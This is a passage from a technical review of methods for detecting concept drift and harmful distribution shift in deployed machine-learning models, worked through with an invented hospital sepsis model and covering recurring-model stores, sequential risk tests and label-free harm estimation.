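All of this assumes the overseer knows which pattern of drift is occurring. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), which covers methods for analyzing business process logs, describes a tool whose user must choose in advance whether to look for sudden or gradual drift. When researchers set it to look for gradual drift in logs with only sudden drifts, it labeled them gradual.

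### Storing models for conditions that return

None of these methods is ideal for a condition that comes back. A reset or a short window discards what the model learned last time. Some ensembles do too. The Accuracy Updated Ensemble, for example, keeps ten decision trees and regularly replaces the weakest, which in summer may be the one that learned from winter patients. The alternative is to store old models and bring one back when its condition returns, but it is difficult to choose the right one.

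*Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (Anderson, Koh and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called ECPF. It uses a drift detector with a warning level, like DDM's, and collects the cases that arrive between the warning and the drift signal. ECPF then tests every stored model on these cases, copies the most accurate one, and trains a new model on the same cases. The copy and the new model both keep learning, and ECPF uses the output of whichever has been more accurate since the drift. At the next drift, it stores the better of the two.

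ECPF avoids storing duplicate models by comparing their mistakes. It computes the share of collected cases on which two models were both right or both wrong. If two stored sepsis models match in this way on 192 of 200 patients, or 96%, they exceed the 95% limit that Anderson and colleagues use, so ECPF keeps only the model with the better overall record. If the two models each made 20 errors but never on the same patient, they would match on only 80%, and ECPF would keep both. ECPF also deletes models that it hasn't reused for a long time.

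Anderson and colleagues tested ECPF on five kinds of simulated stream, each with 400 sudden changes between three to five recurring conditions. ECPF was more accurate than Adaptive Random Forest, a leading ensemble, on three of the five and less accurate on the other two. Its largest lead was 82% to 70%. On eight real datasets, Adaptive Random Forest was usually more accurate, though never by more than 4%, and ECPF took less than a sixth of the computing time. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ECPF beats a leading ensemble only when the changes are sudden and the conditions distinct. In a hospital, where one condition often changes gradually into the next, the main benefit of ECPF may be that it runs faster.

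ECPF recognizes a condition by how well the old models perform, which requires correct answers. A concept fingerprint also uses the inputs. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (Halstead, Koh and colleagues, 2021) describes FiCSUM, in which a fingerprint summarizes a window of 75 cases. It covers each input, the correct answers, the model's answers, its errors and the distances between errors. FiCSUM applies 13 summary functions, such as the mean, the spread and the correlation between successive values, to each of these series. For a model with 14 inputs, the fingerprint contains 13 × (14 + 4) = 234 numbers.

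FiCSUM compares two fingerprints a and b by their weighted cosine similarity:

Sim(a, b) = (Wa · Wb) / (|Wa| |Wb|)

Here W multiplies each number by a weight, which is large if the number normally varies little within one condition and differs clearly between conditions. After a drift signal, FiCSUM runs each stored model on the latest window and compares the resulting fingerprint with the one it stored for that model. It picks the most similar model among those whose similarity is within two standard deviations of their usual value. If none qualifies, it starts a new model. It repeats the check 75 cases later, because the first window may still contain cases from before the change.

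### Mistaking a new condition for an old one

Halstead and colleagues compared the full fingerprint with partial ones on 11 datasets. They scored predictions by kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. In STAGGER, a simulated stream where only the rule for the correct answer changes, fingerprints made from the inputs alone could not distinguish the conditions, and kappa was 0.41, against 0.97 with the full fingerprint. In another stream, the inputs changed as well. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well models were matched to conditions, the error rate alone scored 0.31, the full fingerprint 0.75 and the inputs alone 0.95. Combining the two kinds of evidence is therefore not always best, but it avoids the worst failures. It also does not guarantee the best predictions, since Adaptive Random Forest reached the highest kappa on seven of nine datasets in a further comparison.

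How much harm a wrongly chosen model does depends on what the system does next. ECPF's predecessor, CPF, trained the chosen model directly on the new cases, which could spoil it for its original condition, and ran no new model alongside it. Anderson and colleagues tested both systems with an oversensitive detector on one simulated stream. CPF signaled about 1,600 drifts where there were 400, and its accuracy was 61%, down from 72% with perfect detection. ECPF's accuracy fell only from 73% to 71%. *Mining Recurrent Concepts in Data Streams using the Discrete Fourier Transform* (Sripirakas and Pears, 2018) reports that a rival method's accuracy on electricity data dropped suddenly when the method reused a decision tree with a single split. The paper's own method stores compressed trees, which leave out fine details that may be noise, so a condition can still match when it returns in a slightly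 different form.

Anderson and colleagues argue that a wrong choice can't raise ECPF's overall error, because the new model will overtake the old one. That is reasonable over thousands of cases with immediate answers, but less so at the start. Among the first 20 diagnosed patients, a model with a 10% error rate makes two errors on average and one with a 20% rate makes four, a difference that chance can easily reverse.

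Another mistake is to miss the return of an old condition. ECPF and FiCSUM search their stored models only after a drift signal, which a slow transition may never trigger. SELeCT, which builds on FiCSUM's fingerprints, scores every stored model continuously. It combines the similarity of recent cases with a record of which conditions have tended to follow one another, and it makes a switch back more likely in case the last switch was wrong. Halstead, Koh and colleagues tested FiCSUM and SELeCT on insect data in which the temperature range changed, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts in Data Streams* (2022). When they made each change gradual, over 2,500 cases, instead of instant, FiCSUM's kappa fell from 0.93 to 0.76 and SELeCT's from 0.94 to 0.87.

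In the same study, reusing stored models sometimes helped little. On survey data with two age groups as the conditions, a model that never adapted to drift reached a kappa of 0.24, and a system that was always given the right stored model reached 0.27. An overseer can run this comparison on past data before building a store of models.

### The flu season at the hospital

Researchers disagree on whether a yearly cycle is drift. Webb and colleagues count seasonal change as cyclical drift, while *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), like Žliobaitė, excludes predictable cycles. At the invented hospital, flu season is predictable except for its starting date. The overseer can account for the predictable part by comparing January with the previous January instead of with December. If flu arrives a few weeks early, that comparison will still raise alarms until it reaches the dates when flu was present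 the year before.

If the hospital stored last winter's model, it could test that model as soon as the wards fill with feverish patients. A reset would be a poor choice, since it would discard years of cases for a season that lasts a few months. But few diagnoses are available in the first week, so the part of a fingerprint that relies on correct answers is nearly empty, and the match depends on the inputs. These will resemble last winter's, even late in the season when the new strain spreads among children, because the symptoms are the same and only their meaning has changed. Input-only fingerprints failed in this situation on STAGGER. The overseer can try last winter's model alongside the current one, but shouldn't treat the resemblance as evidence that the old model is safe for children.

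### Slow decline and the choice of reference

Suppose instead that the sepsis model's error rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.2 points every week. The overseer compares each week with the one before. With 700 patients a week, the difference between two weeks has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points by chance, so a rise of 0.2 points is too small to detect. Every comparison passes unless there is a false alarm. After 50 weeks the error rate is 20%, above the 15% limit.

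Comparing new data with a moving reference, such as last week's data, measures the rate of change, while comparing it with a fixed reference, such as data from the original period, measures the total change. Against a fixed reference of 10,000 patients, the rise exceeds two standard errors after about 12 weeks and reaches the 5-point tolerance after 25.

*Precise Change Point Detection using Spectral Drift Detection* (2022) likewise notes that, when comparing data distributions, a detector with a separate reference sample can find slow drift that two adjacent sliding windows can miss. But someone has to choose that sample, and if the system collects a new one after each alarm, it may be unable to detect drift until the sample is complete. At 100 patients a day, a new reference sample of 3,000 patients would take a month to collect.

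Even with a fixed reference, monitoring can't detect a change until enough of it has accumulated. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, inserted artificial drift into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and monitored it against a fixed reference. When the drift was strong, a version of MMD detected 80% of the affected sections and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. When they altered only 0.29% to 0.57% of the values in the column they used as the correct answer, neither of their two best methods reliably detected the change.

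Harmless changes also add up when the reference is fixed. Once the new housing district has opened, the hospital's patients will stay younger than those in the old reference, so a detector that monitors age will keep raising alarms. New thermometers or a change in referrals can likewise move the data further from the reference. After a few years, staff can learn from the alarm only that the hospital has changed since the reference was set.

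Updating the reference regularly can bring back the original problem. If the hospital adopts a new reference every 13 weeks and the error rate rises by 2.6 points within each period, every check against the 5-point tolerance passes, even though the error rate rises by 10.4 points over the year. Treating the two references separately is safer. The overseer can update the input reference after confirming that the model performs acceptably on the new mix of patients, but should keep the limit on risk tied to the original error rate.

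### What timing reveals about danger

The speed of a change is not a reliable sign of whether it is dangerous. At the hospital, the new housing district changes the inputs quickly but may do no harm, while the new strain spreads slowly and puts children at risk.

Recorded data also contain abrupt changes whose harm is unclear. On May 2, 1997, a trial electricity market opened between several Australian states, and the inputs in a well-known dataset changed at once, including three of the five that had been constant until then. The answer to be predicted is whether a price is above or below its average over the past 24 hours. Webb and colleagues found little change in how often each answer occurred, but this is weak evidence that the change was harmless, because comparing a price with its recent average tends to keep the two answers balanced. They did not measure a model's accuracy.

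In 2015, Webb and colleagues measured accuracy in simulations that suddenly changed the mix of inputs but kept the correct output for each input the same. Most tree-based models at first made more errors, and larger changes caused bigger jumps. But many of these models later made fewer errors after a large change than after a small one. In a longer run with one type of decision tree, the researchers compared pairs of streams with and without a large change. A million cases later, the error was lower with the change in 126 pairs, lower without it in 75, and tied in the rest. The change had made some rare combinations of inputs common enough for the tree to learn. A hospital model that doesn't keep learning would have the initial jump in errors without the later benefit.

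Slow change can do more damage than sudden change because it lasts longer. If the sepsis model's error rate jumps by 10 points overnight, the hospital gets 70 extra errors a week, and an overseer who switches to a fallback after one week limits the total to 70. The slow decline adds only one or two errors in its first week, but nearly 1,800 over 50 weeks if nobody notices.

Timing is more useful for judging how long the overseer has to respond. At this hospital, retraining takes about nine weeks under the default settings of Sadeghian and colleagues. If the overseer detects the slow decline after 12 weeks, there are 13 weeks left before the error rate reaches the limit, which is enough time to retrain. After the overnight jump, the error rate is over the limit from the first day, and about 630 extra errors would occur during a nine-week wait. The same total rise can therefore be repairable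 when it is gradual but dangerous when it is sudden. But this calculation assumes the rise in errors is known. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call the connection between a model's loss and real drift vague and say that it depends heavily on the type of model and the setting. A sudden change in the inputs is thus a reason to check quickly, but it doesn't show that errors have risen.

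Timing also suggests which causes to check first. The overseer can compare the date of a sudden change with a list of software updates, new equipment and new admission rules. If a change returns every winter, seasonal causes are the first to check. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) describes duration as critical for telling a fault from concept drift. At the hospital, duration alone isn't enough to tell them apart, because a worn sensor can drift for months and a new treatment guideline can change practice overnight.

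## Testing for harm when correct answers arrive

DDM and similar detectors react to any rise in errors too large to be chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also uses correct answers, but it raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the rise exceeds the tolerance. It limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how often the overseer checks the results.

### The alarm rule

The test starts from the assumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, that any drift is benign, so that the current risk is at most the reference risk plus the tolerance ε. The overseer knows neither risk exactly, only the error rates in two samples, so the test replaces each risk with a cautious bound. U is an upper bound on the reference risk, and the true value exceeds it with probability at most δ₁. Lₜ is a lower bound on the current risk after t new cases. The monitor raises an alarm as soon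 as

Lₜ > U + ε

The reference sample doesn't grow, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough for U. But the monitor recalculates Lₜ after every new case or batch, so the probability that Lₜ ever rises above the true current risk must be at most δ₂. A series of bounds with this property is called a confidence sequence. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) traces the idea to work from 1967.

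If the drift is benign and the alarm still goes off, either U lies below the true reference risk or Lₜ has at some point risen above the true current risk. The chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂. The proof works for any kind of shift, but it requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, such as 0 or 1 per case. Hospital cases are not quite independent when infections cluster.

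Suppose the invented hospital observed a 10% error rate in its reference period, and the upper bound on the true rate is 12%. A simple Hoeffding bound at the 2.5% level needs about 4,600 reference patients to be this tight. Adding the 5-point tolerance puts the alarm level at 17%, two points above the harm limit of 15%, because the reference risk isn't known exactly. A true error rate of 16% would be harmful, but this monitor would probably never detect it.

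Now the observed error rate among new patients is 24%. The one-sided Hoeffding lower bound after n cases is

L = observed error rate − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With δ at 2.5%, L is about 14% after 200 patients, which is too low for an alarm, and about 18% after 500, which is high enough. This illustrative version is valid for a single check after a number of patients the hospital fixed in advance. A continuous monitor needs a wider margin.

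### Why repeated checks break an ordinary bound

Repeated checks add false alarms here, just as daily tests of the inputs do. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 17% and the hospital computes an ordinary 2.5% bound, from the normal approximation, after every 100 patients. The chance of at least one false alarm is 2.5% after the first check and about 10% after ten, and it approaches 100% if the hospital never stops checking.

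Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the effect on simulated yes-or-no data with a true average of 60%. When they checked an ordinary bound at the 10% level only once, its error rate stayed within that level. When they recalculated the bound after each new case, up to 1,000 cases, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%. A confidence sequence kept the error rate below 10% in both settings.

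A Bonferroni correction can make the ordinary bound valid for repeated checks by limiting the false-alarm probability of the i-th check to at most 6δ/(π²i²). These limits add up to δ even over infinitely many checks. If the hospital checks its Hoeffding bound daily, with 100 patients a day, the correction delays the alarm from day 4 to day 9. Much of that delay is unnecessary, because each check uses nearly the same data as the previous day's check and the correction ignores the overlap.

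Betting makes better use of the data. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the error rate is above 17%. After each patient, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − 0.17)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.415 and a correct output multiplies it by 0.915. If the true error rate is 17%, these cancel out on average, and if it is lower, the gambler tends to lose. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 40, with a 2.5% chance of ever doing so wrongly.

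At a 24% error rate with evenly spaced errors, that takes about 235 patients. The Hoeffding bound needs 377, even for a single check, because it allows for the most variable losses possible. But 0.5 is close to the ideal bet for a 24% error rate, and the hospital wouldn't know that rate in advance. A real monitor has to base each bet on earlier cases, which takes extra time.

The betting bound of Podkopaev and Ramdas assumes that the new cases all have the same risk. If the risk keeps changing, they use a different confidence sequence and test the running risk, which is the average of the risks at all steps since monitoring began:

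R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t

### First evidence from images

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tried the test on real data in the experiment with distorted digits described earlier. They gave the network batches of 50 images, set a tolerance of 10 points, and repeated each run 50 times. Clean images set off no alarm, while moved digits consistently did, and did so again with all five networks they trained as a check.

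The second trial used CIFAR-10-C, a collection of distorted photographs of animals and vehicles. The model returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was 1 if the correct label was missing. On clean photographs, the sets were large enough to miss the correct label at most 10% of the time, with 95% confidence. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently set off the alarm. Larger sets, designed to miss the correct label only 5% of the time, reduced the harm from fog, but the heaviest level still set off the alarm.

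These trials show that the test can separate harmful changes from visible but benign ones. They are less informative about long use, because the distortion was there from the first batch and every correct answer was available at once.

### Adding model-made answers

Correct answers are often expensive, while inputs without answers are plentiful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues published in February 2026, lets a second model supply answers for the cases that lack them. The method uses a small number of true answers to correct the second model's mistakes. At each step, it estimates the risk as

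ηA + B − ηC

A is the average loss on the cases without true answers, measured against the model-made answers. B is the average loss on the cases with true answers. C is the average loss on those same cases, measured against the model-made answers instead of the true ones. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with a diagnosis and 1,500 without. The second model predicts that the sepsis model is wrong for 20% of the 1,500. Among the 100 diagnosed patients, the second model predicts 18 errors, but the diagnoses show 24. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 20 + 24 − 18 = 26%. The 20% varies little by chance because it comes from many patients, and the correction also varies little if the second model is usually right.

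The method chooses the weight η from earlier cases. With 15 unanswered cases for each answered one, the best weight is 0.94 if the second model is always right and 0 if its judgments are unrelated to the truth. The alarm rule is the same as before. The guarantee also still holds, however bad the second model is, as long as the cases with true answers come from the same population as the cases without them. But the estimate can now fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the bound has to allow for that wider range. The method is therefore faster than using true answers alone only if the second model reduces the variation enough to make up for the wider range.

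Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true answer and 15 unanswered inputs per step. They mostly allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% at the hospital. In an image task with slowly increasing noise, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only true answers raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true answers raised no alarm.

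Another experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as its questions became harder from step 200. The running risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with model-made answers and step 530 without them. If each step stood for 16 patients, the hospital would get the alarm nearly five days sooner with model-made answers.

The gain depends on the second model. The alarm came at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 supplied the answers, and at step 509 when a much smaller model did. When the researchers fixed η at 1 with the smaller model, the average was step 528, practically the same as with true answers alone. In separate runs without harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target of 15%.

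### When the harm comes late

Both tests can monitor the running risk, which, like DDM's error rate, reacts slowly after a long good period. Suppose the hospital has monitored 10,000 patients at a 10% error rate when the rate jumps to 24%. The average since the start passes the 15% limit only after another 5,600 patients, or eight weeks. It reaches the alarm level of 17% 10,000 patients after the jump, and the alarm comes even later because the tests allow a margin for chance. Zhang and colleagues defend the running risk because they want to detect lasting deterioration, not brief lapses, but eight weeks of excess errors is a serious drawback in an intensive-care unit.

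*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether the risk is within the limit at every step. It uses the betting method, which remains valid for this hypothesis when the risk changes, and it doesn't require independent cases. A late change still causes a delay, because the rule bets nothing while the average observed error is below the limit. If that average covers the whole record, the hospital's monitor would start betting only after the same 10,000 patients.

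Their remedy is a sliding window. A short window reacts sooner, but they warn that it makes false alarms more likely when the latest cases happen to be misleading. They tried the method on satellite images from 16 years, training a model on the first 11 and monitoring it on the last five with a window of 365 steps. The betting method gave the shortest delays of the methods that control false alarms. Comparing the running average with the limit, without a margin for chance, raised some alarms too early.

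Shekhar and Ramdas's detector instead computes one confidence sequence forward from the first case and another backward from the newest. To detect harm, it raises an alarm when the lower bound on the recent risk exceeds the upper bound on the earlier risk. When the overseer knows the risk before the change, the limit on the average detection delay doesn't depend on how long the good period lasted. With a forward sequence alone, the delay grows roughly with the square root of that period's length.

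In exchange, the overseer must accept an occasional false alarm. If each confidence sequence fails with probability α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 cases. With α = 0.001, that minimum is only about 500 patients, or five days at the hospital. Raising it to a year requires an α of about 0.000014, which widens the bounds and so lengthens the delay in detecting a real rise. The delay depends more on the size of the rise, because detecting one half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

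### Late and missing answers

If a final diagnosis takes two weeks, every alarm comes at least two weeks late, and by then the hospital has treated another 1,400 patients. Delay alone doesn't invalidate the tests, but the results are biased if easy cases get their diagnoses first or some patients never get one.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts laboratory results for all patients, although doctors order the test for only some of them. If the model works better for the patients who get tested, its measured performance overstates how well it works for all patients.

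A sepsis alert can also change the outcomes used to check it. Suppose it correctly flags 50 patients who would develop sepsis, and early antibiotics prevent it in 20 of them. The records then count those 20 correct alerts as false alarms, so the model looks less accurate than it is. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, discuss this problem for TREWS, an alert system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Nobody knows what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. If the hospital counts only untreated patients, most of them will be low-risk, and a change in doctors' treatment habits can alter the measured error rate even if the model is as good as before.

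Feng and colleagues compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time. If 20% of untreated patients with a given score used to develop sepsis and 35% do now, something other than the treatment rate has changed. The comparison is valid if treatment depends only on the score and other recorded facts. It can also be valid if doctors use unrecorded facts, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. But the bias may change just when detecting drift matters, because doctors who begin to distrust a model will rely more on their own judgment. In one simulation, this change coincided with the drift, and the power to detect the drift dropped by 30%.

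Feng and colleagues also simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the drift mainly affected high-risk patients, this substantially delayed the alarm because few such patients remained untreated. Waiting longer would not fully solve the problem, since the hospital seldom sees the most informative outcomes. They mention withholding the model's advice from a random group of patients, where that is ethical.

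If answers are missing only because they are expensive, the hospital can have experts review a random sample of records. This also gives prediction-powered monitoring the representative answers it needs. But the sample has to keep up with the patients. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, imagine a hospital that reviews alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month, in line with its patient mix. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are wrong, or 9% in total. If the patient mix reverses and the sample doesn't, the review still shows 9%, while the true figure is about 19%. (They put it at 23%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

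### Harm hidden in an average

A test of the overall risk can miss harm to a small group, as with the dialysis patients earlier. If children are 5% of patients and the new strain raises their error rate from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises by only 2 percentage points, so the hospital has to test children separately.

A separate test for children has much less data. The 4,600 reference patients include about 230 children, so the Hoeffding upper bound on their reference error rate is 19%, and the alarm level is 24%. With an observed error rate of 50%, a single check would need 28 children, or about six days of admissions, to raise an alarm. But if the children's error rate only doubled from 10% to 20%, which is twice the rise that the hospital tolerates, the test would probably never raise an alarm, no matter how many children came in. A larger reference sample of children would therefore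 help more than a longer wait.

Testing many groups also increases the risk of a false alarm. Timans and colleagues note that their guarantee covers one test over time, not several at once. If the hospital monitors 20 groups and divides its false-alarm budget among them, the alarm level for children rises to 27%, and a single check needs 64 children, which takes 13 days. Continuous monitoring with the same kind of bound would take longer in both cases.

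The overseer may also fail to list the group that matters. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose searching for the group, above some minimum size, whose performance has fallen most. They call this an open problem. A search over thousands of possible groups will always find one that did badly by chance, so the hospital would have to confirm the result on new patients. They also suggest testing whether the relationship between patients' features and the model's mistakes has changed, which could reveal a local problem even if average performance stays the same. But the tests they list compare two fixed samples, so an overseer who repeats them every month has to correct for the repeated testing.

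These refinements may not yet matter for most medical AI products. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

### What performance missed during COVID-19

Kore and colleagues object that performance monitoring can overlook important changes even when correct answers are available. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken between 2016 and 2020, and a model that looked for 14 conditions. For each comparison, they drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods separated by 30 days. They measured how well the model distinguished X-rays with a condition from those without it, using the AUC averaged over the conditions.

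The average AUC hardly moved during the first wave of COVID-19, but a version of MMD that compared the images and the model's outputs detected the start and end of the wave with a delay. When the researchers created artificial shifts by adding more patients of one kind, such as men or young adults, to samples of 4,000 images, the average AUC again stayed about the same in most cases.

This is good evidence that a stable average doesn't rule out drift, but it doesn't show that the drift was harmful. If the model kept recognizing the 14 conditions equally well, the shift was benign for those conditions, and a test for harm should not have raised an alarm. Kore and colleagues say that a performance measure can't be expected to detect drift that leaves performance unchanged. Their input test had weaknesses too. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients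 over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images per sample, it missed even a 50% increase in men. They also didn't correct for repeated testing, so some of the alarms over the years could be due to chance.

An overseer can answer part of the objection by testing more losses and more groups. When Kore and colleagues varied the share of patients from each hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%. Scores for single conditions were more sensitive, but noisy. An AUC also doesn't measure how many cases the model misses at the hospital's threshold, but a separate loss could.

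More losses would not have solved the main problem in March 2020. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the model could miss every case without affecting its score for the others. The hospital could have added a loss for missed COVID-19 cases only after doctors had recognized the disease and started to label it. The program that extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports might also have handled the new disease badly. Kore and colleagues recommend treating an alarm about the inputs as a reason to collect new answers and evaluate the model again.

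## Estimating harm before correct answers arrive

Every test in the previous section needs at least some correct answers. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate harm using only the new inputs and the model's outputs. Each relies on an assumption about the shift, one that can't be confirmed from the new inputs.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose 30% of the invented hospital's patients now come from the new housing district, and the model is still 90% accurate on the other 70%. Among the newcomers it might be 95% accurate, because young patients are easy to assess, or only 40% accurate, because the same readings mean something different in them. Overall accuracy is then one of these:

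0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% = 91.5%

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%

The hospital's limit on the error rate is 15%. The model's error rate is 8.5% in the benign world and 25% in the harmful one, but the patient records, the model's outputs and its stated confidence are the same in both. A monitor that receives only this data is equally likely to raise an alarm in either world. If its false alarm rate in the benign world is kept to 5%, it has only a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the harmful one.

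*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even an overseer with perfect knowledge of the old data, including the correct answers, and of the new inputs cannot work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data unless assumptions about the shift leave only one possible P(Y|X), the distribution of correct answers given the inputs. Anyone who knew that P(Y|X) could also write down the best possible model, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that model.

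The overseer can estimate the new accuracy by reweighting the old cases if the change is a covariate shift or a label shift. For covariate shift, the new inputs must also stay within the range of the old ones. (A later section covers this importance weighting, along with optimal transport.) But the overseer has to know which shift is happening, because the same data can give different accuracy estimates under the two assumptions.

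Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have fever with aching muscles, that 20% of other patients do, and that 10% of all patients have flu. A simple model diagnoses flu whenever a patient has these symptoms, and it is wrong for 20% of patients. Now the share of patients with the symptoms rises from 26% to 38%. If this is label shift, flu has become more common, at 30% of patients, and the error rate is still 20%. If it is covariate shift, the share of patients with the symptoms who have flu stays at 31%, and the error rate rises to 28%. If the tolerance is a rise of 5 percentage points, the drift is harmful only under covariate shift.

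*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) proves a similar limit for models that return a set of plausible diagnoses instead of one. Such a model gives each diagnosis a score, which is low if the diagnosis fits the patient, and lists those that score below a threshold. The threshold should be set so that, for example, at least 90% of patients with sepsis get a list that includes it. The right threshold therefore depends on the sepsis scores of patients in the new data who have sepsis, but unlabeled records don't show which patients those are.

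Sepsis might occur only in adults, or it might also occur in children, with symptoms that the model considers a poor fit. The records would be the same in either case. A rule that has to reach 90% in both cases without new diagnoses must list sepsis for many children, and those extra entries are useless if only adults get it. Han and colleagues show that every such rule must add useless entries in this way, no matter how many unlabeled records it has. Listing every diagnosis for everyone would also reach 90%, but it wouldn't help the doctors. The result doesn't apply if the overseer knows that the shift is, say, a pure covariate or label shift.

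They also calculate how many labeled cases it would take to avoid the problem. With two classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, their method needs at least 42 new labeled cases of each class before it can set any useful threshold. Since 11% of patients at the hospital have sepsis, collecting 42 sepsis cases takes about 380 patients, or four days of admissions, once the diagnoses are available. Halving the error in the threshold takes roughly four times as many cases.

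### Estimates from the model's confidence

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer, and the highest probability is the model's confidence. If a model's confidence matched how often it is right, its average confidence on new patients would equal its accuracy. But Garg and colleagues note that for neural networks this match seldom holds on data from a new source.

Their own method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), asks less of the model. It picks a confidence threshold t on labeled reference data so that

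share of reference cases with confidence below t = error rate on the reference cases

and then estimates

error rate on new cases = share of new cases with confidence below t

The hospital's model is wrong for 10% of reference patients. If the least confident 10% of its outputs have a confidence below 0.7, then t is 0.7. When 17% of new patients fall below 0.7, ATC estimates an error rate of 17%. This assumes that the share of patients below t still equals the share the model gets wrong after the shift, though they need not be the same patients.

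Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets with artificial corruption, new subgroups and newly collected data. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is good evidence that the threshold often carries over, at least for modern neural networks on these kinds of shifts, though Garg and colleagues also proved that it can't always do so.

The laboratory's change of units shows how it can fail. Suppose a simple sepsis model uses only lactate and computes

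probability of sepsis = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.8 × lactate))

A healthy patient with a reading of 1 millimole per liter gets a sepsis probability of 4%, so the model is 96% confident that there is no sepsis. After the switch, the same patient's reading is about 9, and the model is 96% confident that there is sepsis. For a patient whose reading changes from 2 to 18, confidence rises from 92% to over 99.9%. ATC would estimate that the model is doing as well as before or better, even though the model raises an alert for almost everyone.

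### Predicting the model's errors

The overseer can train a second model to predict where the first one goes wrong, instead of trusting the first model's confidence. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues use such an error estimator in Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, which otherwise needs correct answers.

The obvious way is to replace each true error with its estimate, but a poor estimator then gives a poor test. Amoukou and colleagues use the estimator only to sort cases into those with high and low expected error. On labeled data, they look for a cutoff at which at most 20% of the flagged cases turn out to have low error. Among the cutoffs that qualify, they take the one that catches the most high-error cases. After deployment, they rely on this inequality:

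share of high-error cases now ≥ share flagged now − share wrongly flagged in the reference data

Suppose the estimator flags 10% of the hospital's reference patients, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. Later it flags 25% of patients. Subtracting the 2% leaves at least 23% with high error. The more sensitive of the paper's two tests compares this with 13%, which is the 8% correctly flagged in the reference data plus the 5-point tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm once the statistical margins shrink below the 10-point difference. These margins come from a confidence sequence, so the overseer can check as often as desired.

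The guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged patients don't become more common. If 12 of the 25 percentage points are wrong flags, only 13% of patients are correctly flagged, which is within the limit, but the monitor would still raise an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their own shifts. Where it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point, so the damage to the guarantee was probably small.

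The largest experiment removed most records of one subgroup, such as houses above the median on some feature, from a model's training data and then gradually brought the subgroup back. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error. Even so, the method caught 83% of the shifts that the same test would have found with true answers, and 11% of its alarms were false. The version that plugs in estimated errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

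This setup favors the method. According to the paper, only the training data lacked the subgroup, so the estimator apparently learned from labeled examples of the subgroup of patients, houses or borrowers that later caused problems. A hospital that has never seen the new group wouldn't have such examples.

A test on US census data is closer to real use. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model to predict income in each state in 2014, then applied it to the other states and to later years. They counted any rise in error as harmful. The method found 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms, and raised the alarm an average of about 430 cases after the shift. At the hospital, that would be a little over four days, without waiting for any diagnoses. Because the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

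### Disagreement between models

Many models can fit the same reference data about equally well. They have to give similar answers for patients who are common in those data, but they can differ on patients who are rare or absent. Disagreement tests therefore look for a model that does well on the reference data but contradicts the deployed model as often as possible on the new patients. If it can contradict the deployed model more often on the new patients than on fresh reference patients, the reference data don't determine the answers for the new patients.

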